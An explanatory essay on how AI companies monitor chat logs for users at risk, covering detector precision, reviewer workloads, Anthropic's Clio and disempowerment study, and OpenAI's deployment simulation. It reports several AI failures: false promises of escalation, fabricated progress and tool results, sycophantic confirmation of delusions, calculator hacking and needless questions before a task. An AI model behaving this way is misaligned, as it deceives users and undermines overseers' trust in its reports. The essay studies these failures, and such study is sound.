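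One case from that period shows what such a search could have found. In May 2025 ChatGPT spent weeks persuading a man named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The tools could therefore detect the behaviour, though the finding does not establish that anyone was running them on his chats at the time. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation for internal review, which shows that a chat model can convincingly describe a reporting system it has no connection to.

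Delusions are also harder to define than threats. Someone in a delusional spiral may never write an alarming sentence, because the harm builds up as the model agrees with one slightly stranger idea after another, so a tool that looks for moments of crisis can miss it. OpenAI has published an estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But an *Observer* investigation, republished as Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), found that the company had not disclosed how it defines or detects AI-associated delusions. Even members of the company's advisory council on well-being did not know how it had arrived at the estimate.

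### Why most flags are wrong

The earlier example of a million conversations showed that detectors of rare events have low precision. At ChatGPT's scale, this can leave reviewers with millions of false flags. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 million people use a chat model in a given week and 0.15% of them, or 1.35 million, are at risk of harming themselves. A detector with 90% recall flags 1,215,000 of these people and misses 135,000. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also wrongly flags almost 9 million users who are not at risk, so only 12% of its flags are correct.

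Users who are about to attack someone are far rarer. Suppose there is one per million, or 900 in all, and the detector's false-positive rate is 0.01%, a hundred times lower than before. It would correctly flag 810 people and wrongly flag about 90,000, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

When the thing a detector looks for is rare, a simple approximation gives the odds that a flag is correct:

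odds ≈ prevalence × recall / false-positive rate

For the dangerous users, the ratio of correct to wrong flags is 0.000001 × 0.9 / 0.0001 = 0.009, or about one correct flag for every 111 wrong ones. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add only 90 correct flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one harmless user in a million.

Companies can reduce the number of wrong flags by checking twice. Suppose a slower, more expensive model rereads everything the first detector flagged, keeps 95% of the correct flags and discards 95% of the wrong ones. The last column of the table shows the result.

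| Illustrative week with 900 million users | Users at risk of self-harm | Users about to attack someone | The same attackers, after a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 1,350,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Correct flags | 1,215,000 | 810 | about 770 |
| Wrong flags | about 9 million | about 90,000 | about 4,500 |
| Precision | 12% | 0.9% | 15% |
| Missed cases | 135,000 | 90 | about 130 |
| Full-time reviewers, at ten minutes a flag | about 42,500 | about 380 | about 22 |

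The second check removes most of the work but causes about 40 more attackers to be missed. Its weaknesses also need to differ from those of the first, because running both achieves little if both models wrongly flag the same crime novel.

How much precision a company needs depends on what it does with a flag. Let p be the chance that a flag is right, B the good done by acting on a right one and C the harm done by acting on a wrong one. Acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

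p > C / (B + C)

Showing a crisis number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. If B is 99 times C, showing the number makes sense whenever p is above 1%, so a detector with 12% precision is easily good enough. A needless police visit is much worse. If it does a third as much harm as a justified visit does good, p has to be above 25%, and none of the detectors in the table reaches that without a person's judgement. These values of B and C are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but the ratio between them explains why the same software can reasonably show a helpline message by itself but should not be able to call the police.

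### How many people it takes to read the flags

The table's figure of 380 reviewers assumes that each of the 90,810 weekly flags takes ten minutes to read, or about 15,100 hours in total, and that each reviewer works a 40-hour week. A real team would need to be larger, because the calculation leaves no time for breaks, training, second opinions or appeals, and ten minutes may not be enough to read weeks of conversation by someone like the imagined user. A company would need more than 40,000 reviewers to read every self-harm flag. That isn't feasible, which helps to explain why companies have to rely mostly on the model's own replies in those conversations.

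Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. The phrase doesn't establish the team's size, since almost any team would seem tiny beside a billion users, and OpenAI's post on community safety doesn't give a headcount. Still, one would expect a backlog. If each flag takes ten minutes, 50 reviewers can read 12,000 a week. If 90,810 arrive each week, the backlog grows by nearly 79,000 a week.

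The order in which the team reads the flags then matters as much as the quality of the detector. Fifty reviewers who picked flags at random would find about 107 of the 810 dangerous users. If the software ranked the flags well, the same reviewers could reach most of the 810, because they would start with the most alarming cases. They also have to read flags quickly, because a user may intend to act the same night. A team that is large enough on average can still be too slow at three in the morning or after a widely reported attack, when many people write about violence at once.

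### Acting without a reviewer

OpenAI plans to have ChatGPT intervene automatically more often. On October 30, 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when a user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens to the same user several times, OpenAI may pause the account. The fullest account of the announcement, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), reports that the safeguards were to start rolling out within weeks. OpenAI has not defined the warning signs or given figures for chats ended or accounts paused.

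Ending a chat takes effect immediately and needs no reviewer. Wrongly ending one also does much less harm than a mistaken ban or referral, so the company can accept a larger share of mistakes. But the people wrongly cut off may include writers, victims of violence and people horrified by their own intrusive thoughts of hurting others. When a user is close to violence, ending the chat may also lose a chance to calm them down. OpenAI says it is working on these measures with experts in mental health and violence prevention. It has not published any test of whether users whose chats are ended become calmer, open a new chat or move to another company's model.

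In the same announcement, OpenAI tightened the limits on what ChatGPT says before a chat has to end. For users of every age, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, even when the detail is available elsewhere online. It won't reconstruct an attack, explain how the attacker obtained weapons or make detailed comparisons of the harm different attacks caused. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). When a user's recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will also be more careful with other information that the user could misuse, as with the imagined user's question about the alarm.

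ChatGPT will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when nothing suggests violent intent. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026) describes the change in the context of growing scrutiny of the risks chatbots pose to young users and of AI companies' role in detecting threats.

To apply such a rule, OpenAI has to know which users are teenagers. ChatGPT uses age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as behaviour. Users estimated to be under 18 automatically get a version with stronger protections. These reduce exposure to graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm, according to a description on the website of ConnectSafely, an online-safety organisation. OpenAI now keeps checking new signals and can move a user into the teenage version later.

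Users will correct only one of the two mistakes that OpenAI's age-prediction system can make. An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version will notice the restrictions and can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company, though that means giving Persona personal information. A 15-year-old whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to complain. Complaints will therefore suggest that age prediction mostly errs towards caution, whether or not it does. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no figure for how many users it wrongly places in the teenage version.

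Since the fall of 2025, OpenAI has let parents link their account to their teenager's and change settings, but parents can't read the conversations. If the software and a human reviewer both find possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message or push notification, telling them only what they need to know to keep their child safe. Since July 2026, parents also get an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, and Constantin reports that the company is working on another alert for paused accounts.

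An alert reaches a parent only if every step before it works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fifth of teenagers in distress have linked accounts, the software flags 90% of those cases, and reviewers confirm 90% of the flags. Parents would then receive alerts in about 16% of all cases (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9). Most of the missed cases would involve unlinked accounts, where a better detector would not help. The later steps can also fail, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found such failures.

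OpenAI said in April 2026 that it would soon introduce trusted contacts for adults. A user names someone in advance, and OpenAI can notify that person if the user may need more support. This is easier to defend than a parental alert or a police referral because the user has agreed to it and chosen who is notified. But it depends on people naming a contact while they are well, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name.

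### What other companies have described

OpenAI's rivals have explained parts of their own arrangements, often in places that make them hard to compare. Anthropic gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations in August 2025, more than a year before OpenAI announced its plan, but for a different purpose. Claude was to use it in extreme cases of persistent abuse, partly as a precaution in case the model has interests that deserve protection. Anthropic instructed Claude not to end a chat when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else, whereas OpenAI intends to end chats with some of these users. Both policies are defensible, and evidence on what happens to people afterwards would help to choose between them.

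Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, went further on age and stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. This removes the need to detect distress in those conversations but makes the age check more important. Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' private chats with its AI characters and see which topics came up. This would give parents a general view of their child's use, whereas OpenAI's alerts concern particular emergencies.

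Google tells Gemini users in its privacy notice that human reviewers read some of their conversations. When the *Observer* asked about psychiatric harm, Google said it works closely with mental health professionals to develop its safeguards, and Character.AI said it had put "tremendous effort and resources" into safety, according to the Pulitzer Center. Neither statement includes a threshold, a sequence of steps or a decision-maker, so neither can be compared with the process OpenAI describes.

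### Who reads the conversations, and why

Every safeguard described so far requires software, and sometimes people, to read what users write in private. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that conversations with an AI should have the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist. Dazed, which quoted the remark, noted that ChatGPT lacks the encryption of WhatsApp or Signal, so OpenAI can read the chats.

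The comparison with therapy partly supports monitoring. Therapists' duty of confidentiality has limits, and since a 1976 court decision, therapists in California have had a duty to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. A police referral over an imminent threat is similar, but the search that leads to it is different. A therapist hears a threat from the patient, while OpenAI's software goes through everyone's conversations to find a few threats. In the illustrative week, strangers would read the chats of about 90,000 harmless people to find 810 dangerous ones.

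Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the 810 would otherwise do and how many of them a ban or a referral stops. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of its referrals by outcome. Review can also reduce safety, because people who expect a stranger to read their words may not write about suicidal thoughts at all, and then neither the model nor a reviewer can help them.

OpenAI also has people read conversations for quality review, which has little to do with danger. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation based on leaked documents, revealed that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers to real users. A contractor reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, summarises what the person seems to want, and then rates and criticises several possible replies. The aims include making the model less sycophantic and stopping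 it from presenting itself as human. This review continues the ranking work that produced InstructGPT, which has included low-paid outside labour from the start. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI had used outsourced workers in Kenya to make ChatGPT less toxic.

The contractors do not see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include what the person has used it for and where they may live. Some prompts ask ChatGPT not to share their contents. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

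OpenAI replied that it first runs the conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, and acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. In its description of the filter, the company states that it can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references. Even after names and addresses are removed, a detailed account of a divorce or an illness may identify someone to people who know them. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

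Quality review and safety review need separate justifications. A safety reviewer opens a conversation because something in it suggests danger. A contractor on Project Lily may open an ordinary one to improve the product, so the user's consent should count for more. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their chats used for model training. Safety monitoring could not offer the same choice, because the users who most need monitoring would opt out. The two kinds of review overlap because an instruction guide tells the contractors to escalate any task with potential safety concerns.

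The 380 reviewers in the illustration are roughly as many people as OpenAI already pays to rate answers in Project Lily, if "hundreds" is accurate. Safety reviewers would need more training and wider access to users' histories, and they would cost more. But a company that can organise reading on this scale to improve quality could probably do the same for safety.

OpenAI says it plans to have fewer people read users' conversations. In a post about its dispute with the *New York Times* over access to user conversations, OpenAI said its long-term plans include client-side encryption, which it believes will make private conversations inaccessible to anyone else, including the company. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers".

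These aims conflict. For a reviewer to read an escalated conversation, some mechanism must unlock it, so the privacy of every other conversation depends on how rarely and accurately the software uses that mechanism. At the illustrative error rates, it would unlock more than a hundred harmless users' chats for each dangerous one. A stricter threshold for unlocking would protect more of those users, but it would also leave more dangerous conversations locked, and nobody could discover those mistakes.

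## Studies of real conversation logs

Measuring how often ChatGPT agrees with a delusion, or how many people write to it about suicide, requires studying conversations in bulk, including the great majority that no detector flagged. This differs from reviewing a flagged chat, where the reviewer decides what to do about one user. Bulk studies use what people actually wrote, which laboratory tests cannot do, but the conversations are private and the most concerning events are rare.

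### Sorting chats that no analyst reads

Anthropic addresses the privacy problem with Clio, a system in which Claude reads the conversations and staff see only descriptions of large groups of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the steps. A model first writes a short description of certain attributes of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. A second model turns that description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then groups the embeddings by putting each one in the group with the nearest average, recalculating the averages, and repeating until the groups stop changing. Claude reads examples from each group, writes a title and a summary, and arranges the groups under broader headings. An analyst can then browse thousands of topics on a map. A run over 100,000 conversations cost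 about $49.

Anthropic instructs the model to leave out private details when it summarises a conversation or a group of conversations. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model then reads the finished summaries and removes any that could still identify a person or a small community, such as a village of a hundred people. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, the team found no private information in the final groups. But those conversations produce far fewer than 5,000 groups, so the audit could easily have missed a leak that affects one group in several thousand.

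To test Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial chats in several languages on known topics. Clio identified the correct broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real chats are probably messier than artificial ones, and it is easier to recognise that a chat is about cooking than that its author is joking. Tamkin and colleagues list sarcasm and slang among the things Clio can misread.

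Clio is most useful for safety when each conversation looks harmless by itself. A request for search-engine keywords is ordinary marketing work, but Clio found a large group of such requests on the same topic from many accounts. Investigators concluded that the accounts were automated and producing spam. They also found accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed all of them. Several of these operations used formats that text-matching software would have missed.

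When Anthropic uses Clio for enforcement, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can trace the results back to individual accounts. A few authorised employees may then read the conversations, so the promise that no person reads them applies to Clio's research on general use but not to enforcement.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's other classifiers. Claude scored how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, and the team looked for groups where its scores and the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and people asking for help with their CVs, possibly because CVs are full of personal information. The classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations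 in a group of role-plays with sensitive themes and no constraints. The team treated Claude's scores as correct, so the comparison could not reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers shared.

Clio looks for many similar conversations, so it is poorly suited to finding one person planning an attack. It is also not designed to estimate how many users are in distress.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

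OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of users and messages that show signs of three kinds of trouble. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The report also gives several measures of how much an update to GPT-5 had improved the replies.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
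|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI counted among users | possible signs of an emergency | explicit signs of possible planning or intent | possible signs of heightened attachment |
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in production traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
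| Acceptable replies in a hard automated test, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

With 800 million users, the percentages in the first row equal about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two columns. These numbers can't be added because some users show more than one kind of sign. The two suicide figures measure different things, since the share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

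These signs are not diagnoses. OpenAI's software analyzes only the text, so it may count someone drafting a monologue for a character, and it will miss a person with psychosis who uses ChatGPT only for recipes. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse. In any group of 800 million people, many are ill or suicidal, and OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use a chat model.

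OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change numbers this low. Suppose 0.05% of users show the signs and a detector catches 80% of them, or 0.04% of all users. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of users, the company will count 0.07%. A slightly looser definition that doubled the wrong flags to 0.06% would raise the count to 0.10%, an increase of more than 40%, even though the users had not changed. OpenAI acknowledged that its detector produces false positives but gave no error rate.

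The company also expected its definitions and methods to change enough that later figures might not be comparable. Applying the old percentages to today's 1.2 billion users would give 840,000 people in the first column and 1.8 million in each of the others. These estimates are reliable only if the users, the definitions and the detector have stayed the same, which is unlikely after a year.

The improvements are harder to interpret than they look in the table. OpenAI measured the falls of 65% to 80% in production traffic against the version of GPT-5 it had released on August 15, whereas the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The post also does not give the starting rate of undesired replies in production traffic, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 40% of replies to 14%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Starting rates are available for the automated tests, but OpenAI chose the test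 conversations because they were likely to make a model fail, so those rates are not the rates in ordinary use.

OpenAI used its own detailed guides to what a good reply looks like both to train the model and to track its performance. Large gains measured against those guides are therefore unsurprising, and they will carry over to users only if the guides are right. Psychiatrists and psychologists provided a partial check by rating more than 1,800 replies. They also found the new model better, though by a smaller margin and against a different older model.

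The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If each clinician approved half of the replies at random, two of them would agree 50% of the time, and 74% would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each approved 80% at random, two would agree 68% of the time, and 74% would be only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. OpenAI calls the agreement "fair". It is enough to show that one model is better than another over hundreds of replies, but the verdict on any single reply depends a good deal on which clinician gives it.

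### Counting what almost never happens

The simplest way for OpenAI to choose which conversations to examine is to take a random sample in which each has the same chance of selection, but measuring rare events this way requires a huge sample. If a model fails in 0.003% of conversations, a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure and contains three on average, which is too few for a good estimate. When OpenAI estimated how often each of five recent models misbehaved in production, it used at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

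YouTube faced the same problem with videos that break its rules. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) explains how YouTube uses importance sampling, or weighted sampling. A classifier that needs little compute first scores every item. Reviewers then look at a larger share of the suspicious items than of the rest, and the estimate corrects for this by giving each suspicious item less weight.

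In an invented example, a company has a million conversations, 500 of which contain what it wants to count. It can afford careful review of 2,000 conversations.

| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Real cases (the company doesn't know this) | 450 | 50 |
| Conversations reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Conversations that each reviewed one represents | 10 | 990 |
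| Real cases found, on average | 45 | 0.05 |

A simple random sample of 2,000 would contain one real case on average and none at all 37% of the time, so the company might well conclude that the problem didn't exist. With weighting, reviewers find about 45 cases. The estimate is

number of cases = sum of 1/π over all the cases found

where π is the chance that the conversation had of being selected. Each case from the high-scoring group adds 10, so 45 cases give an estimate of 450. Each case from the low-scoring group adds 990. About one time in twenty, reviewers will find one there, and the estimate will jump to 1,440. Over many repetitions the average is the correct 500, but a single estimate will usually be slightly too low and occasionally far too high. The size of the jumps depends on how many cases the cheap classifier misses.

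The company needs the 1,000 low-scoring conversations even though reviewers almost never find anything in them. Without them, it would be assuming that its classifier misses nothing, and it would never count a new kind of failure that the classifier did not recognise.

Weighting corrects for how conversations were selected, but not for reviewers' mistakes. If about 500 of a million conversations are real cases, a reviewer who wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand will add about 1,000 false ones to the estimate. This matters more as language models take over the reviewing. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) combines weighted sampling with labels written by a language model. Such labels are cheap enough to allow a much larger sample, which reduces random error but does not correct bias in the labels.

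The same mathematics can estimate how often a model will give a harmful answer to a particular question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes making unsafe versions of a model, which give harmful answers often enough to study, and then correcting for how they differ from the real model. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the real model.

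OpenAI chooses what to examine with its own method, called LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). OpenAI describes it as a combination of logistic classifiers and reasoning models that finds the most valuable data for safety evaluation. A logistic classifier, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, multiplies each number in a conversation's embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, using the same S-shaped curve as the preference model's formula. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing that a reasoning model needs to read the conversation.

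The word "recursively" suggests a loop in which the reasoning model labels some conversations, the classifier learns from those labels and ranks the rest, and the reasoning model then reads and labels the highest-ranked ones. This loop can quickly turn a few examples of a failure into hundreds, which is useful for testing a new model. The company can't use those examples to estimate how common the failure is unless it also records each conversation's chance of selection and weights the conversation accordingly.

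### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic has studied how often talking to Claude might leave people less in charge of their own lives, a harm that is harder to define than a rule violation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) reports an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not their own, or their actions don't fit their values. One of their examples is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Claude might lead this person to believe that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife, even though that isn't their own view. Or it might write a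 public comment that misstates their position, which they send because they are short of time.

The team could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so it mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. A doctor, for example, has the potential to disempower a patient by controlling the prescriptions and knowing more about the illness, though most doctors do not. Claude rated each conversation on a four-step scale from none to severe.

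| Type of distortion | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that distortion had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | the model confirms delusional beliefs or supplies fabricated information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | the user systematically hands moral judgement over to the model | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
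| Action | the user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Anthropic's 0.076% is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.07%, because OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness in a given week, while Anthropic counted conversations in which the model may have misled someone. If each user had ten conversations a week and the severe ones were spread evenly, about 0.76% of users would have at least one. The share of users could be far smaller if the same few people had all the severe conversations.

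The rates are much higher when moderate cases are included, and they vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health, had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. In software development, which made up about 40% of use, the rate was below 1%. Programming's large share of use lowers the average across all of Claude's traffic, so that average understates the risk to someone asking for advice about their marriage.

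Sharma and colleagues used Clio's methods to describe the risky conversations. Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with what the user already believed, or by claiming certainty about things it could not know, such as what another person was thinking. It seldom invented facts. In one group of conversations, users described being followed and watched, and Claude treated social media activity and technical glitches as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". These conversations tended to escalate as each confirmation became the basis for the next suspicion. In another group, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges and specified how many hours to wait before sending them.

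The reliability of the rates depends on the classifiers. A smaller model first screened out irrelevant conversations, and it kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe ratings, so the true rates are probably a little higher. The larger model that did the rating was within one step of a human's judgement more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient standard on a four-step scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it in all but the severe cases, which are the basis of the headline figure. The classifier also made some odd mistakes, such as counting some users who had ordered Claude to call them "Master" as users who treated Claude as their master.

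The last column of the table covers cases closer to actual harm, including people who appeared to have acted on a false belief, such as by ending a relationship, and people who sent a message Claude had written and regretted it. Some users said things like "it wasn't me". But Claude could find such signs only if the user came back to the same conversation and mentioned what had happened. Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they had nothing to complain about. The team therefore thinks these rates are probably a lower bound. The rates are also inferred from what people typed, and nobody contacted the users.

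The team then looked at conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not rule out that the new models caused the rise, but different people may also have begun to leave feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

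A change in who leaves feedback can raise the measured rate of risky conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8% of personal conversations and 1% of all others carry a risk. If personal conversations grow from 10% to 25% of the feedback, the overall rate rises from 1.7% to 2.75%, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. To check whether a rise comes from the model or from the mix of feedback, researchers could run the old and new models on the same conversations and compare their replies.

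Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to the average conversation, for all three types of distortion. This is consistent with the experiment in which people preferred the sycophantic model that made them less willing to repair a conflict. The evidence from Claude covers real use but is weaker on cause, because people who want to be told what to do may give more thumbs-up ratings whatever reply they get.

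A further test avoids that problem by comparing different replies to the same prompt. The team used artificial prompts and checked which replies a preference model scored higher. Anthropic had trained this model to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower the user. Training a chat model on these scores could therefore fail to reduce such replies or make them more common.

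Sharma and colleagues also suggest a more charitable reading, that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. There is nothing wrong with asking a knowledgeable friend to word a difficult email, and someone who asks Claude instead may never regret it. On this view, some conversations the study counts as risky provide a service people want. This reading is strongest for action distortion, where the user asks Claude for the words to use, and very weak when Claude has told a user that their neighbours are spying on them.

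### Searching for failures that no test covers

A company can't count a kind of failure it hasn't thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for such failures. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for those in which the user becomes more upset, frustrated or discouraged. The judges then assess whether ChatGPT did anything to cause this and explain the problem with quotations. Models group these explanations to find common themes.

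One user felt a strong earthquake and asked where its centre was. ChatGPT named a different, weaker earthquake from an out-of-date source and, when the user objected, replied that there was no evidence of a recent one in the area. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT said it would work in the background, which it could not do, and made up progress reports. A third asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT's code deleted entire rows without a backup. The mistake became obvious when the user complained, but a tester who read only the code might have missed it.

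Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec. Searching only these conversations would find violations more efficiently but miss most of them. If the mood worsened in a tenth of conversations, for example, those conversations would contain only about 18% of all violations.

The method is also weakest against sycophancy. A user whom ChatGPT flatters into a bad decision may be delighted throughout the conversation, and the Claude study found that people approve of some of the replies most likely to mislead them. OpenAI says its judges found problems that users seemed not to notice, but these were in conversations where something had already upset the user. In one case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common element of romance scams. In what Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", the judge examined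 the chat only because the message itself was full of distress.

Sheahan tested the judges on a set of conversations that human experts had labelled, with more failures than ordinary traffic contains. GPT-5 was better than o3, and o3 better than o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at estimating how serious they were. Without being told what to look for, the judges also detected known differences between released models, such as GPT-5 making fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o and having a less colloquial tone, which users had been complaining about on social media. This is good evidence that the judges detect real behaviour, but weaker evidence that they detect failures they would commit themselves, since GPT-5 was both the best judge and one of the models that wrote the test replies.

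OpenAI does not use the user's mood as a training target. If it did, the model could learn to keep people happy, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, and mood would no longer be a useful signal.

### Checking the results from outside

Anthropic and OpenAI make the models, store the conversation logs, define the terms and decide what to publish. Their findings may still be accurate, and Anthropic gained nothing obvious by reporting that risky conversations had become more common and that users liked them. But readers can't know which other analyses the companies ran and didn't publish.

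Sharma and colleagues have published the prompts they used to classify conversations, and two of the four researchers have university or other research affiliations outside Anthropic. Anyone can therefore challenge the definitions or test them on other chats, though not on Claude's own traffic. OpenAI brought in more than 170 outside clinicians from a network it had assembled. They could judge the replies OpenAI gave them, but not its estimate of how many users are in distress. To check that estimate, independent reviewers would need to label a random sample of ordinary conversations, including ones the detector did not flag, and publish how often the detector was wrong.

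Even a perfect count from chat logs would not show what happens to users after they close the chat. To learn that, researchers have to ask people, as they did in the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. If OpenAI's estimate applied to that trial's 981 participants, fewer than one would be expected to show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Researchers would need about 143,000 volunteers to expect 100 such people.

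## Replaying past conversations to predict failures before release

Studies of conversation logs find a failure only after users have run into it. OpenAI now also looks for failures before a release with a method it calls Deployment Simulation, in which the unreleased model answers real messages that people sent to its predecessor. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026.

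### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose someone has spent six messages planning a holiday in Japan with GPT-5.2 and then asks for the total cost in euros. To find out what GPT-5.4 would do with such a request, OpenAI goes through these steps:

1. It picks user messages at random from recent production traffic, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. It deletes GPT-5.2's answer and everything that came after it.
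3. GPT-5.4 writes a new answer in an imitation of the ChatGPT environment, including tools such as web search.
4. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track.
5. The team adds anything important to its list of categories, fixes the AI judge's instructions for each category, and counts. If 20 answers in 100,000 break a rule, the forecast for that rule is 20 per 100,000.
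6. After the release, the same judge applies the same instructions to GPT-5.4's production traffic, and the team compares the two rates.

Because the messages are chosen at random, the team can calculate a failure rate directly from the replay. OpenAI's older tests use hard prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models failed, and their failure rates can be very different from those in real use. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed sexual content in response to 6.7% of the hard prompts on that subject, but in about 0.11% of real answers. It did not fail on any of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, but in real use it wrongly helped with such requests 11.4 times per 100,000 answers.

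Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as helping with violence or reinforcing a delusion. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as falsely telling the user that work is going on in the background.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Results varied across categories, as some of the GPT-5.4 figures show.

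| Cases per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| States as fact what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Asks needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helps with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encourages harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
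| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay clearly showed that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance, but the actual rate rose to two and a half times its old level.

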